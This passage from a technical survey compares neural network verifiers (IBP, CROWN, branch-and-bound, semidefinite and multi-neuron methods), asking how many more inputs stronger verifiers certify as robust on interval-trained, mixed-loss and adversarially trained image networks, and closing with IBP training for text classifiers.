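The IBP network at 8/255 gives the cleanest measurement of the gap because its clean accuracy matches the published value, IBP produced the original certificates, and MN-BaB leaves only 13 of 10,000 images undecided. IBP misses between 0.33 and 0.46 points of certified accuracy on this network, and no future verifier can change that by much. On COLT's networks, MN-BaB still leaves 4 to 5 points undecided, even though the original certificates already came from a computationally intensive solver.

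A third of a point can still affect how training methods rank. IBP's 34.97% was slightly behind the published 35.13% for SABR, a mixed-loss method, but IBP's 35.30% is level with SABR's result. The SABR network is still about 3 points more accurate on unperturbed images.

CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained 4.2 points, far more than the other networks. The published network has a clean accuracy of 71.27% rather than the 71.52% its paper reports. This difference is unlikely to account for the gain, but it makes the gain approximate. The 8/255 network has the same problem.

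The original certificates at 2/255 came from CROWN-IBP, not from plain IBP as Müller and colleagues state. Zhang and colleagues normally replace the CROWN-IBP bound with the IBP bound during training, but in this setting they kept the CROWN-IBP bound until the end and also used it to compute the certified error. The 4.2 points are therefore what a complete verifier adds to a linear relaxation on a network not trained to have tight IBP margins, and they aren't evidence of a large gap in interval-trained networks.

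The evidence is therefore thinnest where the gap seems largest, at radius 2/255. Müller and colleagues could not test an interval-trained network there with MN-BaB, because the team whose IBP networks they used had not published one for that radius. The main figure for this setting is still the 5.9 points from 2018.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained the established methods with better-tuned settings. For MNIST at 0.1, a complete verifier certified 98.26% of the images for the IBP network, whose accuracy under attack was 98.27%. For CROWN-IBP, the figures were 98.21% and 98.23%. One or two images in 10,000 remain undecided, compared with 12 in the 2018 experiment. These results show that a complete verifier can easily decide most images for interval-trained networks, but not how many IBP could have certified alone, because the certified figure combines all stages of the verifier.

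In their 2026 comparison, Kaulen and colleagues had to evaluate many training settings, so they searched for good ones by the certified accuracy of an incomplete verifier and used complete verification only for the final assessment. This works if both verifiers rank the settings in roughly the same order, which can happen even when their certified accuracies differ greatly, as long as the difference is similar for every setting. After tuning, they found that newer methods had improved on older ones by much less than originally reported, especially at large radii. Part of the apparent progress had come from comparing carefully tuned networks with poorly tuned ones.

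### Why CROWN can certify fewer images than IBP

A stronger type of bound can even fail to certify some inputs that IBP certifies. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and computed their certified error in three ways. The convex adversarial polytope (CAP in the table) resembles CROWN but does not adapt the slope of the lower line to each neuron. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

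| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.4, IBP certifies 83% of the images and CROWN certifies less than 0.5%. Both sets of bounds are valid, so CROWN's lower figure does not invalidate IBP's result.

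The cause is the lower line that CROWN chooses for an unstable ReLU, and a network with one hidden neuron is enough to show how it can cost a proof. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let the hidden neuron have the input z = 2.5x + 0.5, and let the margin be

m = 0.5 + ReLU(z).

The ReLU's input z ranges from −2 to 3. IBP bounds the ReLU's output to [0, 3], so the margin is at least 0.5. This bound is exact because there is only one path from x to the margin, so nothing can cancel. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 1, which reaches −2 at z = −2. Its margin bound is therefore 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the proof fails.

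The loss grows with the radius. If x varies by 0.2, z lies in [0, 1], the ReLU is stable, and both methods give 0.5. If x varies by 0.5, z lies in [−0.75, 1.75] and CROWN's bound is −0.25, while IBP still gives 0.5. This fits the MNIST rows, in which CROWN is only slightly worse than IBP at a radius of 0.1 but almost useless at 0.4.

CROWN's upper line doesn't cause this problem, because it never rises above IBP's upper bound. In a deeper network, the error from the lower line can spread, because CROWN uses the same lines to compute the ranges of the inner neurons. A range that extends too far below zero can make a stable ReLU look unstable, and CROWN then needs another line.

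Ordinarily trained networks have more unstable ReLUs than interval-trained ones, but CROWN still gives much tighter bounds than IBP on them. Contributions along different paths through these networks cancel heavily, and CROWN tightens the bounds by tracking dependencies far more than its linear relaxation of unstable ReLUs loosens them. Interval training removes most of the cancellation, so CROWN has hardly anything to gain, while its relaxation still adds error. In a network with no cancellation and no unstable ReLUs, both methods would give the same exact bounds.

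The damage varies between networks. Müller and colleagues compared IBP, DeepPoly (a linear relaxation of the same type as CROWN) and MN-BaB on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and found little difference between the three on interval-trained networks. Replacing IBP with DeepPoly also did not reduce the worst-case loss of their IBP network. Adding CROWN after IBP on such a network will probably help little, but a low result from CROWN alone is inconclusive until IBP has also been run. α-CROWN avoids the fault because its optimised slopes can return to 0 wherever that is better.

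The advantage of CROWN-IBP, which uses a linear relaxation only to bound the margins, disappears during training. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the IBP margin bound from the CROWN-IBP bound and averaged the difference over the training images. The CROWN-IBP bounds were much better at the start of the warm-up, but by the end the difference was close to zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Gains on some margins and losses on others could also average out to nearly zero, but the result rules out a general advantage.

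### Why few proofs remain to be found

Training at a larger radius raises τ, which narrows the range of margins that IBP misses. If R is the true radius of the margin, that range runs from R to R/τ. For the four-layer networks in the previous section, τ was 0.977 after interval training at 8/255 and 0.803 after training at 2/255, so IBP would miss margins from R to 1.02R in the first case and from R to 1.25R in the second. Relative to R, the second range is about ten times as wide as the first. The gaps that Gowal and colleagues measured at these radii, 0.48 and 5.90 points, differ by a factor of twelve. The close agreement is partly luck, because the networks are different and the formula is exact only for linear ones, but the direction and rough size are as expected.

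On MNIST, the gap is also smaller for the network trained at the larger radius. It is 0.69 points for the network trained at 0.2 and at most 0.16 for the one trained at 0.4, even though every test of the second network used larger perturbations. Radii are comparable only within a dataset, because an ε of 8/255 (about 0.03) is large for CIFAR-10 and very small for MNIST.

Interval training leaves few unstable ReLUs for linear relaxation or branching to work on. In CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 1.18% of the ReLUs were unstable after interval training, compared with 65.5% after PGD training. They counted with IBP's own ranges, which overstate the number for the PGD network, but the difference is too large for that to account for it. The remaining looseness in the interval-trained network comes mostly from the affine layers. A complete verifier can remove it with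 little branching, which explains why MN-BaB and the attacks together settle almost every image.

The fast methods also decide most images because few margins are close to the limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certifies 31.56% of the images, and another 65.23% are misclassified or successfully attacked. A stronger verifier could therefore certify at most the remaining 3.21%. At 2/255, the remainder is 10.79%.

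The loss function helps produce this separation. With two classes, an image whose IBP margin bound is zero contributes a loss of 0.69. At a bound of 1 the loss is 0.31, and at 3 it is 0.05. Training therefore keeps raising the bound after the proof succeeds, at least on the training images. Developers add more slack by training at a larger radius than they intend to certify. Gowal and colleagues used a radius 10% larger on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and up to twice as large on MNIST.

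### A small gap can be a sign of lost accuracy

A network that gives every image the same scores has exact IBP bounds, so a complete verifier adds nothing to them. Real interval-trained networks classify much better than that, but verifiers agree on them partly because the networks respond less to their inputs. This makes them easier to verify and less accurate.

Gowal and colleagues found that robust networks had extremely sparse first-layer filters compared with an ordinary network. Every zero weight removes paths whose contributions might have cancelled, which tightens the bounds but also removes information. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity. ReLU activations are also sparser after interval training. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, Müller and colleagues found 26.2% of ReLUs active after interval training, compared with 36.5% after PGD training.

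Interval training greatly reduces accuracy. At 2/255, the PGD-trained network in the 2018 comparison misclassified 15.5% of the images without perturbation and 42.0% under attack, while the interval-trained network misclassified 29.8% and 45.1%. The solver could prove nothing useful about the PGD-trained network in the time allowed, but that network may well be the more robust of the two. The interval-trained network's small gap is not evidence against this.

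Low accuracy also makes gaps look small as a share of the total error. At 8/255, the interval-trained network misclassifies 50.5% of the unperturbed images, and no verifier can certify those. IBP fails to certify a further 17.9% that the network classifies correctly. The solver proves 0.48 points of these robust, or just under 3%. At 2/255 the corresponding share is 23%, more than twice the 10.6% in the first table. The correctly classified images that IBP leaves unproved are the better denominator for deciding whether to run a verifier, because it can succeed only on those images.

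Developers can recover some accuracy by adjusting the training loss, but this widens the gap between the IBP error and the attack error. Zhang and colleagues retrained the large CIFAR-10 network from the 2018 study with IBP, lowering the weight on the clean loss to zero by the end of the warm-up in one version and to one half in another. The last column gives this gap, which is the most that a stronger verifier could add.

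| ε | Final weight on clean loss | Clean error | IBP error | Attack error | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 50.40% | 4.79 points |
| 2/255 | ½ | 33.77% | 58.48% | 50.54% | 7.94 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 68.73% | 2.08 |
| 8/255 | ½ | 49.01% | 72.68% | 68.14% | 4.54 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 68.88% | 78.91% | 76.95% | 1.96 |
| 16/255 | ½ | 59.46% | 80.85% | 76.97% | 3.88 |

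Keeping half the weight on the clean loss lowers the clean error by 5 to 9 points and hardly changes the error under attack, but it raises the IBP error by 2 to 3 points. IBP alone therefore makes the more accurate network look less robust, though its bounds may simply be looser. The attack errors are lower limits, so confirming this would require a complete verifier, which Zhang and colleagues did not run here. But the possible gain from a stronger verifier roughly doubles at 8/255 and 16/255, so it is worth asking about the final weight on the clean loss even when the developers describe their method as plain IBP.

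## Networks for which stronger verifiers certify many more inputs

When the training loss gives IBP's bounds a weight of 1% or less, rather than at least 50%, a stronger verifier can add far more certified inputs. On some of these networks, branch-and-bound certifies almost two thirds of the test set and IBP certifies none of it.

### The same mixed-loss networks under three verifiers

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* contains the clearest measurement. It covers three losses: CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, which blends the logarithms of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. In the two-neuron example with α = 0.1, Exp-IBP gives 0.54, just below CC-IBP. The team certified each network with IBP alone, then with the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds, and finally with branch-and-bound.

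| Dataset | ε | Loss | α | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | CC-IBP | 0.1 | 94.30% | 96.37% | 98.43% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 0.01 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | CC-IBP | 0.3 | 92.22% | 92.22% | 93.46% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 0.08 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
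| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.095 | 0.00% | 47.87% | 61.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.5 | 33.88% | 33.88% | 35.04% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.01 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.04 | 0.01% | 22.96% | 26.18% |
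| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-IBP | 0.05 | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.05 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.05 | 0.19% | 11.42% | 13.30% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certifies none of the 10,000 test images for any of the three networks. CROWN certifies about half of them, and branch-and-bound adds 11 to 14 percentage points. On the two ImageNet variants, CROWN certifies 86% to 91% of the images that branch-and-bound certifies.

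At the larger radii, by contrast, CROWN certifies no inputs that IBP misses, as with purely interval-trained networks, and branch-and-bound adds only 0.8 to 1.3 points. These radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. Knowing only that a network was trained with CC-IBP, a user could therefore expect IBP to miss anywhere from about one point to all of the inputs that stronger verifiers certify.

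The weight α explains most of this difference. CC-IBP's blended margin is positive when IBP's lower bound is above −(1 − α)/α times the margin at the adversarial example. At α = 0.5, the ratio (1 − α)/α is 1, so an adversarial margin of 3 can offset an IBP bound down to −3. At α = 0.01, the ratio is 99 and the same margin can offset a bound down to −297, so training provides little incentive to make IBP's bound positive.

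But α alone does not determine how many more inputs a stronger verifier certifies. The MTL-IBP network for MNIST at 0.1 used a weight of only 0.01, and IBP still certifies 96.67% of the images. The network was trained at 0.2, twice the certified radius, which left some margin in the bounds at 0.1. The CC-IBP network for the same setting has almost the same certified accuracy under branch-and-bound, but IBP certifies 4.1 percentage points less than branch-and-bound on that network, compared with 1.7 less on the MTL-IBP network.

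The choice of verifier can also change which training method appears better. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* lists a published certified accuracy of 52.85% for an interval-trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The CC-IBP network reaches 52.37% with CROWN, but with branch-and-bound it is 11 points ahead of the interval-trained network. It is also 13 points more accurate on unperturbed inputs.

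### Training with the verifier in mind

A score of 0.00% under IBP is not a defect in these networks, because their developers chose α for certification by branch-and-bound. For CC-IBP, they found the best trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy near α = 0.01 at 2/255 and near α = 0.5 at 8/255. Branch-and-bound is less effective at 8/255, so training has to do more to make the networks verifiable.

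Verification can take so much computation that it limits training. On downscaled ImageNet, the team therefore ran branch-and-bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05. They suspect that smaller values would have given better networks.

De Palma found a similar effect with his teacher networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, increasing the weight on the teacher penalty first raised certified accuracy and then lowered it. Certified accuracy peaked at a smaller weight when he certified with CROWN and IBP than when he used branch-and-bound.

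Branch-and-bound still leaves some robustness undecided. De Palma retrained CC-IBP and measured attack accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At 2/255, 69.0% of the images withstood the attacks and the verifier certified 63.5%, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap was 3.6 points on TinyImageNet, 3.2 on the downscaled ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Existing verifiers can therefore certify most of the robustness that IBP misses in the three small-radius settings.

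### How IBP-R and COLT networks get their certificates

Neither IBP-R nor COLT trains on IBP's margin bounds, so tight bounds have to come almost entirely from the verifier. Earlier methods of this kind sometimes get them by encoding part of the network as a mixed-integer program.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* used branch-and-bound instead. For each image, the verifier repeatedly runs an attack with different settings to look for an adversarial example. α-CROWN computes the range of every inner neuron once, before the first split, and the verifier reuses these ranges in all later cases. This saves time but makes the bounds somewhat looser, since a split could narrow the ranges in later layers. β-CROWN then bounds the margin in each case, starting from the multipliers of its parent case. The time limit is 1,800 seconds per image, and the verifier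 stops earlier if a timeout looks likely.

The order of the splits matters a great deal. The paper's own rule, called UPB, gives each unstable ReLU the score

(−ℓu/(u − ℓ)) × weight of its upper line in the margin bound.

The first factor is the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU, and splitting the neuron removes the whole term. A ReLU with the range [−2, 2] and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.1. One with the range [−0.1, 2] and a weight of 1 scores 0.095, so the two are about equally worth splitting. The weights come from the bound the verifier has just computed, so scoring every neuron takes about one backward pass.

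These are the averages over three training runs on CIFAR-10, with COLT retrained by the same team:

| Training method | ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.7% | 61.9% | 3.8 points |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% | 4.4 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.9% | 31.7% | 28.7% | 3.0 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 31.9% | 27.9% | 4.0 |

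The paper does not report how many inputs IBP alone certifies here, but the number is probably close to zero given the low τ of these networks at 2/255.

The experiment measured verification time per input on the correctly classified images among the first 500 in the test set, using three splitting rules. SR ranks splits by estimates based on a looser relaxation. FSB uses similar estimates to shortlist splits, then computes bounds for each split on the shortlist.

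| ε | Splitting rule | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | UPB | 113 s | 931 | 5.7% |
| 2/255 | FSB | 128 s | 1,244 | 6.2% |
| 2/255 | SR | 216 s | 5,185 | 11.7% |
| 8/255 | UPB | 237 s | 936 | 12.6% |
| 8/255 | FSB | 243 s | 795 | 12.9% |
| 8/255 | SR | 304 s | 6,745 | 15.1% |

All three rules use the same bounds, but SR times out on twice as many images as UPB at 2/255. Two complete verifiers with the same bounding method can therefore reach different certified accuracies within the same time limit.

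The time is spread unevenly across images, which the averages don't show. If each timeout counts as the full 1,800 seconds, the images left undecided at timeout account for over 90% of the total time under UPB. The images that the verifier settles then take only about 11 seconds each at 2/255 and 13 seconds at 8/255. For networks like these, the verifier therefore achieves most of its gain over IBP quickly.

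### Networks trained only on attacks

Certified accuracy falls far below attack accuracy for De Palma's teacher networks, which were trained only on PGD examples. In this table, attack accuracy covers the whole test set, while certified accuracy covers only the first 500 images.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
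| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

The samples behind the last two rows differ in difficulty from the full sets. On TinyImageNet, the verifier certified 32.6% of the first 500 images for the student network but an average of 27.6% over the full set, so the sample is easier. On the downscaled ImageNet, it certified 5.6% of the sample and 14.1% of the full set for the student, so the sample is harder. The true gap for the teacher is therefore probably somewhat wider than the table shows on TinyImageNet and somewhat narrower on ImageNet.

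IBP probably certifies almost none of these images, since Mao and colleagues measured a τ of about 0.001 after PGD training at 2/255. Almost all the images in the 72-point gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy at 2/255 therefore remain undecided, even after ten minutes of branch-and-bound per image.

Branching doesn't help more because, by a rough count, there are far too many unstable ReLUs to split in every combination. For the IBP-R images that the verifier settled, it needed about 1,000 cases on average, which is the number produced by splitting ten ReLUs in every combination. PGD training leaves about two thirds of the ReLUs unstable by IBP's count, and a network of this kind has some 230,000 of them. Tighter bounds would lower the number of unstable ReLUs, but not plausibly to anywhere near ten. Branch-and-bound succeeds when a few splits push the bound above zero, so the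 bound must be close to zero before the first split.

On larger images, certified accuracy falls even further below accuracy under attack. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* cites 57.7% accuracy under attack at radius 4/255 for an adversarially trained network on full-size ImageNet. The highest certified accuracy in the literature at that time was 9.54%, at radius 1/255 on the 64 × 64 version. The paper's own methods raised it to 13.3%. Some of the difference may arise because attacks overstate robustness, but nobody can currently measure how much.

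### What the verification competition measures

Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, can give a more optimistic impression. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won that edition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A tool gains 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes, gets none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

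A tool that scores 100 on a benchmark therefore did at least as well as every other tool, but it may still have failed on most of the properties. The scores also combine proofs with counterexamples. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which may total no more than six hours across all properties. With 100 images, that is at most 3.6 minutes each on average. The ranking helps users choose a complete verifier, but they can't use it to predict how many more inputs that verifier will certify than IBP on their own network.

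The leading tools all use methods that avoid the dependency loss that makes IBP loose on ordinary networks. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds, PyRAT and fourth-placed CORA propagate zonotopes, and NNV and nnenum, which came next, use star sets, which also keep linear dependencies between neurons.

The best tool can also depend heavily on the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists more than a dozen properties of a vision transformer (an image classifier built on attention layers) that one tool proved in about a second each and for which no other tool has a result. A property left unproved in a competition table may therefore be provable with a different method.

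### Constraining a few neurons jointly

Multi-neuron constraints reduce the relaxation loss without splitting the problem, but computing them for a whole network takes too long. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them for only two or three neurons at a time. The method scores the unstable neurons by how much they affect the output bounds, picks the highest-scoring ones in one layer, and looks for linear constraints that involve all of them. It bounds each constraint separately for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid in every case.

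The two-neuron example shows what this can achieve. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the ReLU inputs. The upper line allows each h to exceed z/2 by at most 1, so linear relaxation lets the two excesses add up to 2. A joint constraint bounds their sum,

(h₁ − z₁/2) + (h₂ − z₂/2).

The sum h₁ + h₂ − x₁ equals x₁ when both ReLUs are on, −x₁ when both are off, and x₂ or −x₂ in the two mixed cases. Each of these values is at most 1, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. The margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ is therefore at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum. The verifier checks four cases to find this constraint but doesn't have to split the rest of the problem.

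Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, as a step before branching. They compared it with DeepPoly, the linear relaxation Marabou normally uses, and with joint constraints on nearly all unstable neurons. The networks are small, fully connected MNIST classifiers, and the perturbations are ℓ∞. The first two rows cover 100 images at ε = 0.02, and the others cover one image at radii from 0.02 to 0.08. A query counts as solved if it ends in a proof or a counterexample, and each query had a time limit of almost four hours.

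| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Joint constraints on a few neurons | Joint constraints on nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
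| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The second row accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement. DeepPoly already solved nearly every query on the first network, and the additional constraints solved no new queries on the fourth. In the last column, constraining nearly all the neurons solved every query on one network but none on three others, because the tightening used up the time.

These networks have at most a few hundred hidden neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about CNN7. It also starts from a weaker verifier than α,β-CROWN. Still, better initial bounds helped even though DeepPoly computed all the later ones.

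### Semidefinite bounds for Euclidean perturbations

Semidefinite methods have made their largest recent gains on a different kind of perturbation. An ℓ₂ ball of radius ρ contains every input whose changes satisfy

(x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + … ≤ ρ².

An ℓ2 ball allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many, but not large changes to all of them. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual linear relaxations do badly here. α-CROWN bounds each neuron's activation with lines chosen from that neuron's range alone, so the lines must also hold at the corners of a box, which lie outside the ball. In n dimensions, these corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is, or about 55 times as far for 3,072 dimensions.

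An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, encloses the neuron values in both a box and an ellipsoid whose axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix generally tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses a thin, tilted one can be much larger than it. Axis-aligned ellipsoids are therefore subject to the wrapping effect, as boxes are.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape by storing the previous ellipsoid and the weights that transform it. It also optimises the slopes of its linear bounds freely. An exact treatment would require a large matrix to be positive semidefinite, which takes too much computation to enforce, so the method uses a stricter condition based on diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Checking this takes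 only sums, and in convolutional layers most of the entries are zero.

Chiu and colleagues tested it on networks trained normally or adversarially, without any restriction that would make ℓ₂ verification easier. All figures are shares of the test images. Verifiers that used branching had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | ρ (ℓ₂) | α-CROWN | β-CROWN with branching | New method, no branching | New method with branching | Attack accuracy |
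|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

On these networks, a tighter bound helped more than a larger search. Without any branching, the new method certifies at least twice as many images as β-CROWN does with branching, and it takes 4 to 25 seconds per image on average, compared with 105 to 147 for β-CROWN. It also certifies more images than BICCOS, which adds constraints to branch-and-bound and certifies between 3.5% and 30.5%.

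The table is consistent with the poor results on De Palma's teachers, because its perturbations are much smaller in ℓ∞ terms. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ₂ ball of radius 32/255 contains an ℓ∞ box only if ε is at most about 0.58/255, less than a third of the usual 2/255. The networks are also smaller than CNN7. Chiu and colleagues show how to extend the method to other norms, but their experiments cover only ℓ₂ and do not include IBP. The results are good evidence that some adversarially trained networks can be certified, but not that certification at 8/255 in ℓ∞ is any closer.

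### The largest gains come at middling tightness

Suppose the margins of the test images are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true radius of the margin is 1. Then 90% of the images are robust. A verifier that overestimates the radius by a factor k certifies only the images with margins above k:

| Network | Factor k for IBP | Factor k for the stronger verifier | IBP certifies | Stronger verifier certifies |
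|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1.1 | 1.02 | 89% | 89.8% |
| Middling | 30 | 2 | 0% | 80% |
| Very loose | 1,000 | 15 | 0% | 0% |

The stronger verifier tightens the bounds most on the very loose network, by a factor of 67, but it certifies no more images there because 15 is still too large. On the middling network, a smaller improvement is enough to certify 80% of the images. These numbers are invented, but the measured cases follow the same pattern. Interval-trained networks and mixed-loss networks at 8/255 match the first row, mixed-loss networks at 2/255 match the second, and De Palma's CIFAR-10 teachers match the third.

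IBP certifies nothing in either of the last two rows, so we can't use its result to distinguish them, but we can often use a linear relaxation. CROWN certified about half the CIFAR-10 images on the mixed-loss networks at 2/255, which was a good sign that branching would certify more.

A low result from linear relaxation is less conclusive, especially on small networks, where branching can certify many more inputs. Chiu and colleagues also tested a fully connected MNIST network at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.0. α-CROWN certified 1.5% of the images and β-CROWN certified 39%, while accuracy under attack was 50.5%. On a large convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, neither verifier certified any images, and β-CROWN used its full 150 seconds on every image.

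The second network, however, was easy to certify with a different method. Its developers had trained it to limit how far its output can move for a given ℓ₂ change in the input. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change certified 77% of the images, in one second each. This was close to the network's 84% accuracy under attack, which is the most any verifier could certify. A verifier that does well in competitions can therefore give loose bounds on a network even when a much simpler method that matches the network's training gives nearly tight ones.

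## Text, control and monotone networks

In image classification, the permitted inputs already form a box, but in text they are separate points, so IBP first needs a box that encloses them. In control, a network may have only two or four inputs, so a verifier can split the input box into pieces and bound each one. Some networks have exact IBP bounds, whatever loss they were trained with, because none of their weights is negative.

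### Turning word substitutions into a box

A text classifier represents each word by a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a text with a similar one chosen from its eight nearest neighbours. The median film review in their IMDB data has 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test. For each coordinate of each word's vector, they take the smallest and largest values among the original word and its substitutes. These ranges form the box that IBP propagates.

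The box can be much larger than the set it encloses. Nine points in 300 dimensions may need a box with 2³⁰⁰ corners, almost none of which are word vectors. Suppose three interchangeable words have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them is [0, 2] × [0, 2], which also includes (2, 0). A neuron that computes v₁ − v₂ outputs 0 for all three words, but IBP gives it the range [−2, 2].

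A change of coordinates removes this looseness. If the network first replaces (v₁, v₂) with (v₁ + v₂, v₁ − v₂), the three words become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). The smallest box containing them is now a line segment, and IBP computes the difference exactly. Jia and colleagues pass each word vector through a trainable affine layer and a ReLU before drawing the box, so the network can learn such coordinates. This takes little computation because each word has only a few substitutes, which the network can process one by one.

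Since the attacker may change every word independently, this box loses nothing by letting all the words vary at once. It is too loose if the attacker may change only a few. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allow up to δ typing errors or synonyms per text and replace the box with a simplex. This shape has one corner for the original text and one for each single substitution. To cover δ substitutions, they move each substitution corner to δ times its distance from the original. They run all the corners through the first layer, keep the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and use ordinary IBP after that.

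Suppose a neuron adds up one number per word in a 20-word text, and an attacker may substitute up to three words. If each substitution raises its word's number by 1, the sum can rise by at most 3. The simplex bound is also 3, while the box bound is 20. But the simplex isn't always tighter. If one substitution adds 1 and the other 19 add 0.1 each, the sum can rise by only 1.2, while the box bound is 2.9 and the simplex bound is 3. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both at the first layer and keep the smaller.

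### What IBP training achieved on text

Jia and colleagues trained several small architectures with IBP, including convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks. They then searched for harmful substitutions in the test texts:

| Training | IMDB, accuracy under attack | SNLI, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With substituted texts added | 35% | 71% |
| IBP | 75% | 75% |

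The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker may change only one of the two. IBP training raised accuracy under attack by 40 points over the less compute-intensive method on IMDB, but by only 4 on SNLI. The accuracies under attack are upper limits on the share of test examples that IBP certified, which the paper describes as a large fraction.

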